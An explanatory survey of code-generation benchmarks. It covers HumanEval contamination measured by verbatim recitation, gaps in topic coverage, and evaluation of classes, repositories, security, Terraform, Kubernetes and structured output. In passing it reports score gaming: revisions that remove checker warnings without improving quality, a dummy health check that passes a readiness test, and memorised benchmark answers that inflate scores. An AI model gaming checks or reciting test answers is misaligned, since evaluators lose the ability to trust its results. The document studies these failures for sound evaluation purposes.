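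After solving problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. Problem 67 is about counting fruit in a basket, and its docstring misspells "example" as "examble". ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base both reproduced the misspelling. A model could conceivably invent a similar exercise, but not with the same wording, numbers, solution and misspelling.

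A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the full signature and docstring, including the examples, followed by the full reference solution. Differences in spacing and capital letters don't matter, but renaming a single variable rules out a match. By this standard, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, MiMo 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

These percentages are best read as minimums, since a model can have seen a problem without reciting it word for word. If the prompt alone is enough for a match, DeepSeek's figure rises to 22.0% and Hy3's to 18.9%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no match doesn't prove the training data were clean.

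The paper introduces an Anti-Hack score to show how much of a score depends on leaked problems. It is the share of all 164 problems that a model solves in an ordinary test run, with every leaked problem counted as wrong. ERNIE solved all 164, but 158 of them had leaked, so its Anti-Hack score is 6 out of 164, or 3.66%.

The published scores also make it possible to work out how well each model did on the problems it had not recited in full, shown in the last column (all scores in per cent):

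| Base model | Problems recited in full | HumanEval score | Anti-Hack score | Score on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 158 | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 121 | 98.78 | 25.76 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 | 76.37 | 67.84 | 75 |
| Hy3-preview | 11 | 88.72 | 82.62 | 89 |

The Anti-Hack score counts every problem detected as leaked as a failure, so it is a lower bound on what a model could do without the leak rather than an estimate of it. An expert programmer who had read all the answers beforehand would score zero. The score can still be too high as a lower bound, because solved problems count in full if their leak went undetected.

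For ERNIE, 3.66% is almost certainly far too low. Hy3 scored 89% on HumanEval while reciting only 11 problems, so current base models seem able to solve most of the benchmark without memorisation. ERNIE's results on MBPP also suggest that the figure is too low. Its Anti-Hack score there was 83.6%, and still 69.0% when reciting the task description alone counted as a leak.

Removing the leaked problems, as Riddell and colleagues did, would give almost the opposite result. MiMo's score would hardly change, because the model also solved about 98% of the 43 problems it had not recited in full. MiMo may have been able to solve nearly all of HumanEval without the leak, or most of the 43 may have leaked too. For ERNIE, removal leaves only six problems, too few to support any conclusion. When nearly a whole benchmark has leaked, the only way to find out how much the leak raised a model's score is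 to test the model on new problems of similar difficulty.

### Why HumanEval+ appears to have leaked less

HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, yet by the strict rule it appears to have leaked far less. These are the shares of problems recited, in per cent:

| Base model | HumanEval, prompt and solution | HumanEval+, prompt and solution | HumanEval+, prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 6.1 | 98.8 |
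| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 7.9 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The difference arises because Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions for HumanEval+, and the strict rule compares a model's text with the solutions in the benchmark under test. ERNIE reproduces nearly all the prompts, but it apparently follows them with OpenAI's original solutions, which don't match the rewritten ones. The low figures in the middle column therefore don't mean that HumanEval+ is safer from leaks, because a model that has memorised a correct solution from HumanEval can use it to pass the HumanEval+ tests too.

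The Anti-Hack score depends heavily on what counts as a leak. ERNIE's ordinary score on HumanEval+ is 84.76%. Its Anti-Hack score is 78.66% if a leak must include the new reference solution, but 1.22% if the prompt alone is enough.

Memorisation could partly explain ERNIE's 15-point drop from HumanEval to HumanEval+. A model that repeated OpenAI's 18 defective solutions would pass the old tests and could fail the new ones, which could account for up to 18 of the 25 problems that make up the drop. But GPT-4 also solved 20 fewer problems on HumanEval+ in 2023, and ordinary mistakes may explain ERNIE's drop just as well. Comparing ERNIE's failed answers with OpenAI's solutions would show whether it had repeated them, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

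## Which kinds of programming the problems leave out

HumanEval tests only a small part of programming. Every problem asks for one short function that needs nothing beyond Python's built-in features and standard library. Researchers who sorted the problems by hand found that most come from a few beginner topics.

### What HumanEval and MBPP contain

Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, had five postgraduate computer science students label all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP. For each problem, the students chose the one concept that mattered most from a list of 38 and rated the problem easy, medium or hard. These are the results, in per cent of problems:

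| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common concepts | 72.1 | 77.3 |
| All intermediate concepts, such as sorting and recursion | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All advanced concepts, such as trees and graphs | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Rated easy | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| Rated medium | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Rated hard | 0.6 | 0 |

The five most common concepts are mathematics, control flow (loops and conditions), basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts have no problems, including object-oriented programming, linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking (a search method that undoes choices that cannot lead to a solution).

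A label records only a problem's main concept, so a problem that involves sorting may not count as a sorting problem. The difficulty ratings are even rougher, and all five students agreed on only 39% of those for HumanEval. The students all had experience of competitive programming, so they probably found more problems easy than a beginner would. But even a generous correction would leave few hard problems in either set.

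The solutions are also short. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 7.8 lines for HumanEval, while *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.5 for HumanEval and 6.8 for MBPP. The two HumanEval figures probably differ because the papers don't count the same lines.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, found a similar concentration. By their count, 77% of MBPP's test problems are about mathematics or lists. For HumanEval, they studied the mistakes of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder and sorted what makes a problem difficult into seven types:

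- irrelevant detail in the description
- newly invented terms or rules
- a shortcut that takes mathematical or lateral thinking
- unstated common knowledge
- edge cases
- many steps or constraints
- knowledge of Python and its packages

Another 17.7% of the problems had none of these difficulties and needed only elementary skills. A further 20.1% mainly required a little knowledge of Python. Models rarely failed problems in either group, so more than a third of the benchmark hardly tested the models even then.

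Both teams wrote harder sets to fill the gaps. MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) has 30 problems for each of the seven difficulties. On average, each problem has a 168-word description and 14 tests. GPT-4o, which scored 91.0% on HumanEval, scored 51.1% on MHPP and 36.3% on the problems with a shortcut. PythonSaga has 185 problems spread almost evenly over the 38 concepts, and GPT-4 solved 12.4% of them. These 2024 scores are now out of date. A year later, *Seed-Coder* (2025) reported that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 36.2% on MHPP, above the 29.6% that Dai and colleagues had measured for GPT-3.5.

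Missing topics are only one cause of the low scores. Dai and colleagues deliberately made their problems difficult. Yadav and colleagues took theirs from two coding sites and retold them as stories. For example, finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became finding the longest row of cars at a show with no repeated brand. A model that can apply the right method to the original problem could still fail to apply it to the story.

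Later benchmarks classify problems differently. *FullStack Bench* (2024) sorts 3,374 problems by area of application. One area, basic programming, covers data types, variables, control structures, functions and simple input and output, which is close to the mix of topics that dominate HumanEval. *CodeEval* (2026) sorts its problems by Python concept and includes asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for a slow operation.

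### Calling libraries

Most Python programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or sending data over a network. BigCodeBench tests whether a model can use them. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), its 1,140 tasks involve 723 functions from 139 libraries, in seven areas including visualisation, networking and cryptography. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 libraries per task. Each answer is still a single function, so BigCodeBench is also a function-level benchmark, but writing that function requires knowing what each library offers and how to combine the pieces.

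Tasks have an average of 5.6 tests each, fewer than in HumanEval, but the tests cover 99% of the branches, the alternative paths through the code. The prompt has two versions, one with a detailed docstring and one with a short instruction like those users write. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that models scored 8.5% lower on average with the short instruction.

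The 8-billion-parameter Seed-Coder solved 53.3% of the full BigCodeBench set in 2025 and 26.4% of the 148 tasks labelled hard. Hard tasks need more than two libraries, have longer solutions than average, and are ones that earlier models failed more than half the time, so low scores on them partly reflect how they were selected. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports far lower scores on the full set, between 6.5% and 23.8%, for four code models of about the same size. The models differ in quality, but the prompt and the installed library versions may also matter, so comparing BigCodeBench scores from different papers is risky. All five models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading models would do.

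### Writing methods that depend on one another

HumanEval has no tasks that involve writing a class, which groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. In a class for a bank account, one method might add money and another refuse a withdrawal if the balance is too low, so both have to store and read the balance in the same way.

According to *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024), the 2023 benchmark ClassEval has 100 Python classes with 412 methods in total, for jobs such as running a bank or a chat system. The model gets a skeleton with the class's name, its initial data and a description of each method, and has to write the code for every method. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) reports an average of 33.1 tests per class. The tests check individual methods as well as the whole class.

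Writing ClassEval took 500 hours of work. ClassEval-Pro automates most of the process and produces larger classes, with about nine methods each instead of five. It merges pairs of classes from GitHub repositories created since January 2025, such as a database query builder and a game player's inventory. Language models write the tests and reference solutions, and other models judge whether the tests match the task. ClassEval-Pro keeps a task only if the reference solution passes every test and the tests run at least 90% of its lines.

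They ran five models from 2025, with these results when a model wrote the whole class at once (pass@1 in per cent):

| Model | Methods correct | Whole class correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 84.2 | 45.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 83.0 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.3 | 27.9 |

*ClassEval-Pro* takes the gap between the two columns as a sign that models struggle to coordinate methods. The gap alone doesn't show this, because a class fails if any one of its methods does. If each of nine methods had an independent 84.2% chance of being correct, all nine would be correct 21% of the time. Qwen3-480B did better than that, so its mistakes tended to fall in the same classes.

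The paper's annotators examined 500 failed classes and attributed 56.2% of the failures to faulty logic and 38.0% to broken dependencies. In one class, the initial data included a field called `_session_id`, but a method tried to read `session_id`. All five models also scored lower when they wrote each part of a class without seeing the others. GPT-5.1 surprisingly came last, behind a much smaller open model, and each model had only one evaluation run, so the ranking is less reliable than the overall level of the scores.

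Classes written for a benchmark may also be easier than those in real software. *OpenClassGen* (2025) describes a study in which models scored 84–89% on synthetic classes and 25–34% on classes from real projects.

### Using code from the rest of a project

Most functions in working software call other code in the same project. Yu and colleagues analysed the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, and found that over 70% of the functions used something beyond the language and its standard library. All of the functions in HumanEval use only the language and its standard library.

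The CoderEval benchmark has 230 Python functions from 43 projects and 230 Java functions from 10 projects. Thirteen experienced engineers helped choose functions that come up in ordinary work. They also wrote new descriptions of the functions, since the original descriptions might have been in models' training data. The harness puts each generated function back into its project and runs the tests there.

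Yu and colleagues sort the functions by the most distant thing they depend on. The table gives the results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in Python, with the number of problems worked out from the published percentages:

| What the function needs | Problems | ChatGPT pass@1, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in features only | 35 | 52.3 |
| Python's standard library | 28 | 15.4 |
| A public library | 21 | 21.4 |
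| Other code in the same class | 55 | 8.7 |
| Other code in the same file | 68 | 21.0 |
| Code in another file of the project | 23 | 9.6 |

HumanEval covers only the first two rows. ChatGPT solved 35.9% of the problems in those two rows combined and 15.5% of the rest. The difference was larger in Java, 64.9% against 19.7%.

These scores are out of date, and the experiment was also unfair to ChatGPT in one respect. The prompt contained the function's signature and description but none of the surrounding code, so ChatGPT had to guess the names of functions and variables it could not see, which a human programmer could not do either. In PolyCodeEval, searching the repository for related code raised GPT-5.4's score on single functions by 23 points, which indicates how much the missing code matters.

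CoderEval's tasks are also simpler than much real work. Yu and colleagues excluded functions with ten or more references to outside code, and *DevEval* (2024) reports an average of only 1.73 dependencies among the CoderEval functions that have any. Later benchmarks supply more context. According to *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), RepoExec, for instance, gives the model selected code from other files and then runs the model's answer.

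Coding agents can now look through a project themselves, and models can differ far more on tasks that require this than on short functions. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran several current models on HumanEval+ and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks written in 2026 for 91 existing repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 96.4% and 96.1% on HumanEval+, but 75.2% and 15.5% on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE tasks require planning and tool use as well as knowledge of the project, so the 60-point gap has several causes, none of which showed in the HumanEval+ scores.

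### Code that works but is slow, unsafe or hard to change

Unit tests don't normally show how a function copes with large inputs, whether an attacker could misuse it, or how easily another programmer could read and change it. This function calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)

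assert fib(10) == 55
assert fib(12) == 144
```

The function is correct and passes both tests in a fraction of a second. But it recomputes the same values because each call starts two more. For n = 12 it makes 465 calls, and for n = 50 it makes about 41 billion, which would take more than an hour at ten million calls per second. A loop that keeps the last two numbers needs about 50 additions.

A test with a larger input and a time limit would catch slow code, but HumanEval's tests often use small inputs, and three of its original reference solutions were too slow. Finer measurements of speed are difficult because running times vary from run to run. Kadam cites a study in which repeated timings of the same code varied by 12%, while counts of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) instead has generated programs play games against one another, where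 a slow program can lose by running out of time.

Security flaws are even easier to miss. Suppose a function adds up the numbers in a line of text by passing each one to Python's `eval`, which runs whatever code it receives. The function returns the right total for every ordinary test, but if the text comes from a stranger on the internet, the function also runs any command the stranger types.

SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories, tests for both correct behaviour and security. In its original results, 57% of one agent's solutions were functionally correct, but only 11.8% were secure. When Kadam ran current leading models on SusVibes, each model's pass rate was still 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Both sets of tests apply to the same code, so the gap reflects security rather than the difficulty of getting the program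 to work.

Readability is the hardest of these qualities to measure. Automatic checkers count things such as overlong functions or unused variables, which may not be what makes code hard to follow. Language models can rate readability, but in one comparison that Kadam cites, their ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. SlopCodeBench tests more directly whether code is easy to change, by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The best agent passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and by the benchmark's measure the structure of the code got worse in 77% of the runs.

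### The October 2026 review and re-evaluation

Kadam's paper mainly reviews 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to make generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Of these studies, 84% checked whether the code still worked, but only 11% measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve. A method for making code more secure might therefore also make it slower or harder to read without anyone noticing.

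Claude models did much of the screening and data extraction for the review. Kadam checked the decisions. A second person repeated a sample of them and agreed with 80% of the choices about which full papers to include. The review also left out 687 of the 1,777 papers it sought because their full text was unavailable. These weaknesses could shift the percentages by several points but could hardly turn 11% into a majority.

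For the second part of the paper, Kadam ran models on separate benchmarks for correctness, security, readability and speed. These are the results for the four main models with a single answer per task:

| Model | HumanEval+ pass@1 (%) | Server programs both correct and secure (%) | Readability and upkeep warnings per 1,000 lines | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 | 58.5 | 21.4 | 78.1 |
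| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 79.4 |

The security column comes from BaxBench, which tests each program and then attacks it. Claude leads Gemma 4 31B in that column partly because more of its server programs work. The speed score is based on instruction counts, and a higher score means faster code. The model with the lowest HumanEval+ score had the best speed score of the four.

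Kadam extended the comparison to 13 models and found that those that solved more new contest problems also wrote safer code with fewer warnings, but their code was hardly any faster. Correctness therefore gives some indication of which models write more secure and tidier code, but not of whether a particular program is safe.

The re-evaluation also tested ten ways of improving code quality, giving each the same number of calls to the model. A simple alternative was to generate several answers, discard those that failed the example tests in the prompt, and keep the one with the fewest warnings from automatic checkers. With four calls per task, this matched or beat careful prompting, planning, self-criticism, a second model as reviewer, and retrieved examples in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures not used to select the answer. With one call, asking for good code increased the number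 of readability and maintainability warnings on all four models.

When the models revised their code using the checkers' warnings, more than 60% of those warnings disappeared. But for all four models, an AI judge rated the revised code lower than the code chosen by simple selection. Improving a score is easier than improving the quality it is meant to measure, especially when the same kind of tool provides both the feedback and the score.

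The revisions also seemed to break working code. Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ fell by 9.9 points and Claude's by 6.2. On programming contests held after the models' training, neither score changed by more than the margin of error. Kadam offers two explanations. The models may have memorised HumanEval answers that revision then disturbed, or scores of 96% may have had more room to fall than to rise. The experiment can't separate the two. Someone who tested only on HumanEval+ would have concluded that revision does serious damage to correctness, though the contest results showed no sign of it.

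Finally, Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat simple selection by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse. All these results come from one author, and the last comparison used only one model. Kadam did check the readability results with a second AI judge and two human raters, who also found no clear advantage for the ten main techniques over simple selection.

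### What a narrow test is good for

Benchmarks that cover more kinds of programming take more work and money to build and run. CoderEval needs working installations of 53 projects. Kadam's experiments used 13.7 million requests to models and cost about $64,000 in fees, not counting training. HumanEval's harness needs little more than Python and finishes in minutes, so other researchers can repeat a result cheaply.

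When a model fails a HumanEval problem, a reader can usually find the mistake by comparing a few lines of code with a short description. When an agent fails a task in a large repository, the cause may be its code, its search for the relevant files, the installation or the tests. Larger tasks don't guarantee better tests. An independent judge disputed the tests' verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repository tasks, compared with 1.4% on DeepSWE.

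OpenAI's team compared HumanEval's problems to simple interview questions, and Google named its set Mostly Basic Python Problems. Neither team presented its set as a measure of software engineering. Other people later used the scores to rank models for programming in general.

*Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at a workshop thought sets of about 200 problems work well as smoke tests, which are quick checks for major failures. They compared these sets to opinion polls, which can detect a landslide but not settle a close race. If a model's HumanEval score drops from 95% to 80% after a change to its training, it solves about 25 fewer problems, far more than chance would explain, and its developers learn within minutes that something is wrong.

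## Configuration files, API specifications and other formats without a function to call

HumanEval's tests call a function, but many files that programmers write contain no function to call. A Terraform file lists the servers, databases and networks that a company wants from a cloud provider. A Kubernetes manifest specifies which programs should run on a group of machines and how traffic should reach them. An OpenAPI document describes a web service's addresses, the data each one accepts and the data it sends back.

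Terraform files and Kubernetes manifests are declarative, meaning they describe a desired state. A separate tool compares that state with what already exists and makes the necessary changes. Running Terraform twice on the same file normally creates the resources on the first run and changes nothing on the second, so the effect depends on what was there before. An OpenAPI document only describes an API. None of these files returns a value, so MultiPL-E's method, which checks first-order values for equality, cannot test them.

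### A Service that receives no traffic

A file of this kind can be valid and still not work. The official troubleshooting guide, Kubernetes' *Debug Services*, describes the mistake in this shortened manifest as a common one:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: hostnames
spec:
  selector:
    app: hostnames        # the label the Service looks for
  ports:
  - port: 80
    targetPort: 9376
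---
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: hostnames
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      run: hostnames
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        run: hostnames    # the label the Pods have
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: hostnames
        image: registry.k8s.io/serve_hostname
```

A Pod is one running copy of a program, and the Deployment in the second half keeps three of them running. The Service gives the Pods a shared address and forwards requests to those whose labels match its selector. The selector is `app: hostnames`, but the Pods have the label `run: hostnames`. Kubernetes starts the Pods and creates the Service, but the Service's list of destinations stays empty, so no request gets through. Kubernetes accepts the manifest because someone could add Pods with the right label later.

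A benchmark can check such a file at four levels:

| Level | What the check establishes | A fault it would catch here |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The file is valid YAML | An unclosed quotation mark |
| Schema | The fields exist and have the right types | `replicas: three` instead of `3` |
| Agreement between parts | Names and labels that refer to each other match | `app` in one place, `run` in the other |
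| Behaviour | The deployed system answers requests correctly | The wrong `targetPort` |

The manifest passes the first two levels and fails the third. Detecting the wrong port requires the fourth level, which means starting the program and sending it a request. The program listens on port 9376, but the Deployment doesn't mention that number, so comparing the two halves of the file can't reveal a mistake in `targetPort`.

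Even schema errors can go unnoticed without a separate check. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Debug Pods*, misspelling the key `command` as `commnd` can produce a Pod that starts normally but ignores the intended command.

### Why comparing with a reference fails

A cheaper method is to compare the model's file with a reference file, as researchers did with code before HumanEval. These two port settings have the same effect:

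```yaml
# reference
ports:
- port: 80
  targetPort: 9376

# model's answer
ports:
- targetPort: 9376
  protocol: TCP
  port: 80
```

Key order doesn't matter in YAML, and Kubernetes defaults to TCP if a file gives no protocol. A text comparison still reports a mismatch if two files order their keys differently or only one specifies TCP. Reading both files into dictionaries before comparing them removes the difference in order, but not the extra protocol key. Kubernetes fills in defaults when it stores a file, so a harness could compare the stored versions instead. Those could still differ between two working manifests, because each can use its own labels as long as it uses them consistently.

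Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CloudEval-YAML*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark has 1,011 problems about Kubernetes and two networking tools, Envoy and Istio. Only 337 of the problems are different tasks, because each also appears in a shortened version and in Chinese. For most of them, a test script starts a small virtual Kubernetes cluster, applies the model's file and checks the result. Xu and colleagues also compared each answer with a reference in several ways. These are average scores from 0 to 1 for three models, all now superseded:

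| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.629 | 0.612 | 0.355 |
| Identical text | 0.092 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| Identical after reading into dictionaries | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.020 |
| Partial match, with allowed alternatives | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.276 |
| Passes the test script | 0.515 | 0.412 | 0.085 |

GPT-4 passed the tests on 51.5% of the problems but matched the reference on only 19.8%, even when order was ignored. An equality check would therefore have rejected at least three fifths of its working files. BLEU has the opposite problem, because it gives credit to files that don't work. GPT-4's BLEU score was only 3% higher than GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 passed 25% more of the tests.

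The partial match in the fourth row depends on comments in the reference file that mark which values may vary. For example, either of two versions of the Ubuntu operating system may be acceptable. Of the scores that don't require running the test, partial match was the most useful for predicting the test result, but someone has to think of the acceptable alternatives in advance.

### Checking Terraform without creating anything

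*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 458 tasks for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and checks each answer against a list of requirements instead of a single reference answer. The harness runs the command `terraform plan`, which works out what Terraform would create and how the pieces depend on one another, without creating them. A policy engine then checks this plan against rules written for the task, and any design that satisfies them passes. For a task that requires a database proxy with a certain connection timeout, for instance, the rules check that the proxy exists and that the timeout is between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds.

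GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks with one sample each. Kon and colleagues contrast this with 86.6% on EvalPlus's Python problems. The higher score is probably from a later version of GPT-4 than the one Liu and colleagues tested in 2023.

The rules miss some errors, as HumanEval's tests do. Many AWS tasks need a role that determines what a service may do. Kon and colleagues check that the role exists and that its policy isn't empty, but not what the policy permits, so a role with the wrong permissions would pass. A successful plan doesn't guarantee a successful deployment either. Qiu, Kon and colleagues point out in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* that a program can pass Terraform's checks and still break a requirement of the cloud provider.

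The benchmark also had faults that could fail correct answers. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran its reference solutions in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, and only 59% passed `terraform plan`. Some had syntax errors or referred to missing files, while others used obsolete settings. The researchers also corrected the rules for 117 of the 458 tasks because those rules contained errors or fitted the reference solution too closely. Terraform benchmarks need more maintenance than tests of simple Python functions because cloud providers keep changing their services.

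On the repaired benchmark, GPT-4o solved 27.1% of the tasks. Its answers to 288 tasks failed technical validation, with 774 errors in all. Of these errors, 1.5% were in syntax and 94.5% were violations of the schema, most often a setting that the AWS resource didn't have. Another 46 answers passed validation but broke the task's rules. A benchmark that checked only whether the files were well formed would have missed nearly all of these problems.

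Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the tasks and recorded the stage at which each answer failed. `terraform validate` checks the file against the schema before the plan and the rules:

| Model | Solved | Failed validation | Failed plan | Failed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26 | 144 | 7 | 9 |
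| GPT-4o | 77 | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 116 | 28 | 14 | 28 |

GPT-4o solved 77 tasks, a score of 41.4%, compared with 27.1% in the study by Nekrasov and colleagues. The two versions of IaC-Eval differ in their tasks, prompts and Terraform releases, so their scores aren't comparable.

Models do poorly on these tasks in large part because they lack reference knowledge. When Qwen could search the documentation, its score rose from 14.0% to 45.7%, mainly because it failed validation less often. An engineer would also look up the names of the settings, so a score without documentation probably understates how useful a model is in practice.

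GPT-4o reached 84.4% when it could consult documentation and retry up to three times with the error messages. In 14 of its remaining failures, its answer broke the task's rules. Eleven of these answers lacked particular internal names, such as "example", that the rules required but the task never mentioned, and these failures disappeared once the prompt included the rules. Jouini attributes the other three to faults in the rules. So none of the 14 is good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't do the task. Four other tasks failed at the plan stage because they need a zip file that the harness doesn't supply.

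*Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing and modifying infrastructure code in Terraform and two Amazon formats. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) tests models on changes to an existing codebase, using unit tests to check the result. Mistral Large's edits fitted into the codebase 89% of the time, but only 14% of its answers were correct.

### Deploying the answer

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, deploy everything. Each of their 136 tasks gives an agent the source code of an application and a description of how it should run. The agent writes or repairs the configuration and can try it out. The harness then discards the agent's running system, rebuilds it from the submitted files in a clean environment, and checks four things in order:

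1. The software builds.
2. The programs start and stay ready for a set period.
3. The system behaves correctly. Services answer requests, for example, and an alert goes off when the harness causes a fault but stays silent when the system is healthy.
4. The deployment meets the stated requirements, such as the number of copies and the ban on passwords in plain text.

The last two checks both run if the first two succeed, and a task counts as solved only if all four pass. Seven models solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks, with one attempt per task. They did not include the strongest models of the time. Claude Opus 5 was tried separately on earlier versions of the ten tasks that all seven had failed, and it solved four.

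The seven models made 952 attempts in total. The software built in 900 of them (95%), also became ready in 790 (83%), and passed everything in 639 (67%). A benchmark that checked only whether the software built would have counted 261 failed deployments as successes.

A test that stopped at readiness would also be easy to exploit, because Kubernetes decides whether a Pod is ready by running a health check that the configuration defines. Ding and colleagues submitted a configuration whose health check tests nothing, and it passed the second stage but failed the later checks on behaviour.

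Deployment tests can reveal expected values in the task description, much as MBPP shows some of its assertions in the prompt. In an early draft of FDE-Bench, the description given to the agent contained 58 of the 61 values used in the hidden checks. A simple program could solve the pilot tasks by copying the description into configuration files, so the tasks didn't require any understanding of the application. Ding and colleagues discarded those results, rewrote the descriptions, and now reject any task that such a program can solve.

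Ding and colleagues also found that a correct deployment can fail for reasons unrelated to the files. Two of their quality checks failed on a machine short of memory and passed when the machine was idle. Checking that a system stays ready over a period, rather than at one moment, reduces this problem, but they haven't yet measured how often results change when the same files run again.

### JSON and other structured output

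Models often have to answer in a fixed format, usually JSON, so that other software can read the answer. A JSON Schema specifies which fields the answer must contain and what type each value has. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) collects about 10,000 real-world schemas and compares six systems for constrained decoding. As the model writes, these systems block any token that would break the schema. The benchmark measures their speed, how many kinds of schema rule they support, and the quality of the answers. Its results depend on the decoding software as well as the model, so they don't measure the model's knowledge of JSON alone.

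An output can follow a schema and still contain wrong values. If an invoice is for 100 euros, `{"total": 1000}` satisfies a schema that requires a number. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema. It also cites evidence that forcing a model to use a format can make the content worse, so a benchmark that scores only compliance could reward output with worse content.

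*StructEval* (2025) covers several formats, including JSON, XML and YAML. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026), which builds on it, describes two kinds of task: writing structured output from a plain-language description, and converting one format into another. On one group of conversions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 61 out of 100, with scores for individual conversion types ranging from 27 to 88.

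Data conversion is the only task in this section for which HumanEval's method nearly works. A harness can load the original JSON and the converted YAML into dictionaries and check that they are equal, because both files contain only plain data. The same test on a Kubernetes manifest would reject many working answers, because manifests with different data can produce a system that meets the requirements.

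### Three different tasks with an API specification

An API is the set of requests that a program or service accepts from other software. A model can write an API specification, build a service from one, or use an existing service. These tasks need different tests, and a score on one is weak evidence of ability on the others.

*BaxBench* (2025) measures the second task by giving the model an OpenAPI document and having it write the server. The document fixes the addresses and data formats, so a harness can test the server automatically by sending it requests, without knowing how its code works. A precise specification also helps the model. Compared with the same requirements in plain text, the OpenAPI version raised the share of correct servers by 7.9 percentage points for o3-mini, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

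Neither BaxBench nor the infrastructure and structured-output benchmarks above test whether a model can write an OpenAPI document. Checking the document against a schema is easy, but a valid document can still describe an endpoint that the service doesn't have. A better test would generate requests from the model's document, send them to a working service and compare the responses with the document. It would also need a complete list of the service's endpoints to catch any that the model left out.

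For the third task, some benchmarks measure how well models use software libraries, whose functions also form an API. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) lists one that counts incorrect uses of 100 Java APIs and another that measures success with 200 Kotlin APIs. Calling a web service is harder to test because the call may change something. If a model books a flight, the harness has to check that it made the right booking and made it only once. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench include such calls, but an agent can also fail by misunderstanding the customer, so the score doesn't isolate skill at calling APIs.

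### SQL and hardware designs

Some languages without ordinary functions can still be executed, and SQL is the clearest example. A harness can run a query on a sample database and compare the rows it returns with the expected ones. The same survey lists Spider, a 2018 set of 10,181 problems whose queries are scored by comparing their text and parts with a reference and by running them. SQL now has so many benchmarks that Koohestani and colleagues give them a separate table in their review.

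Running a query on one sample database can miss errors, as any test with few inputs can. A query for customers over 30 returns the same rows as one for customers aged 30 or over if no customer in the database is 30. Testing on several databases, with some rows chosen to expose such mistakes, makes a wrong query less likely to pass.

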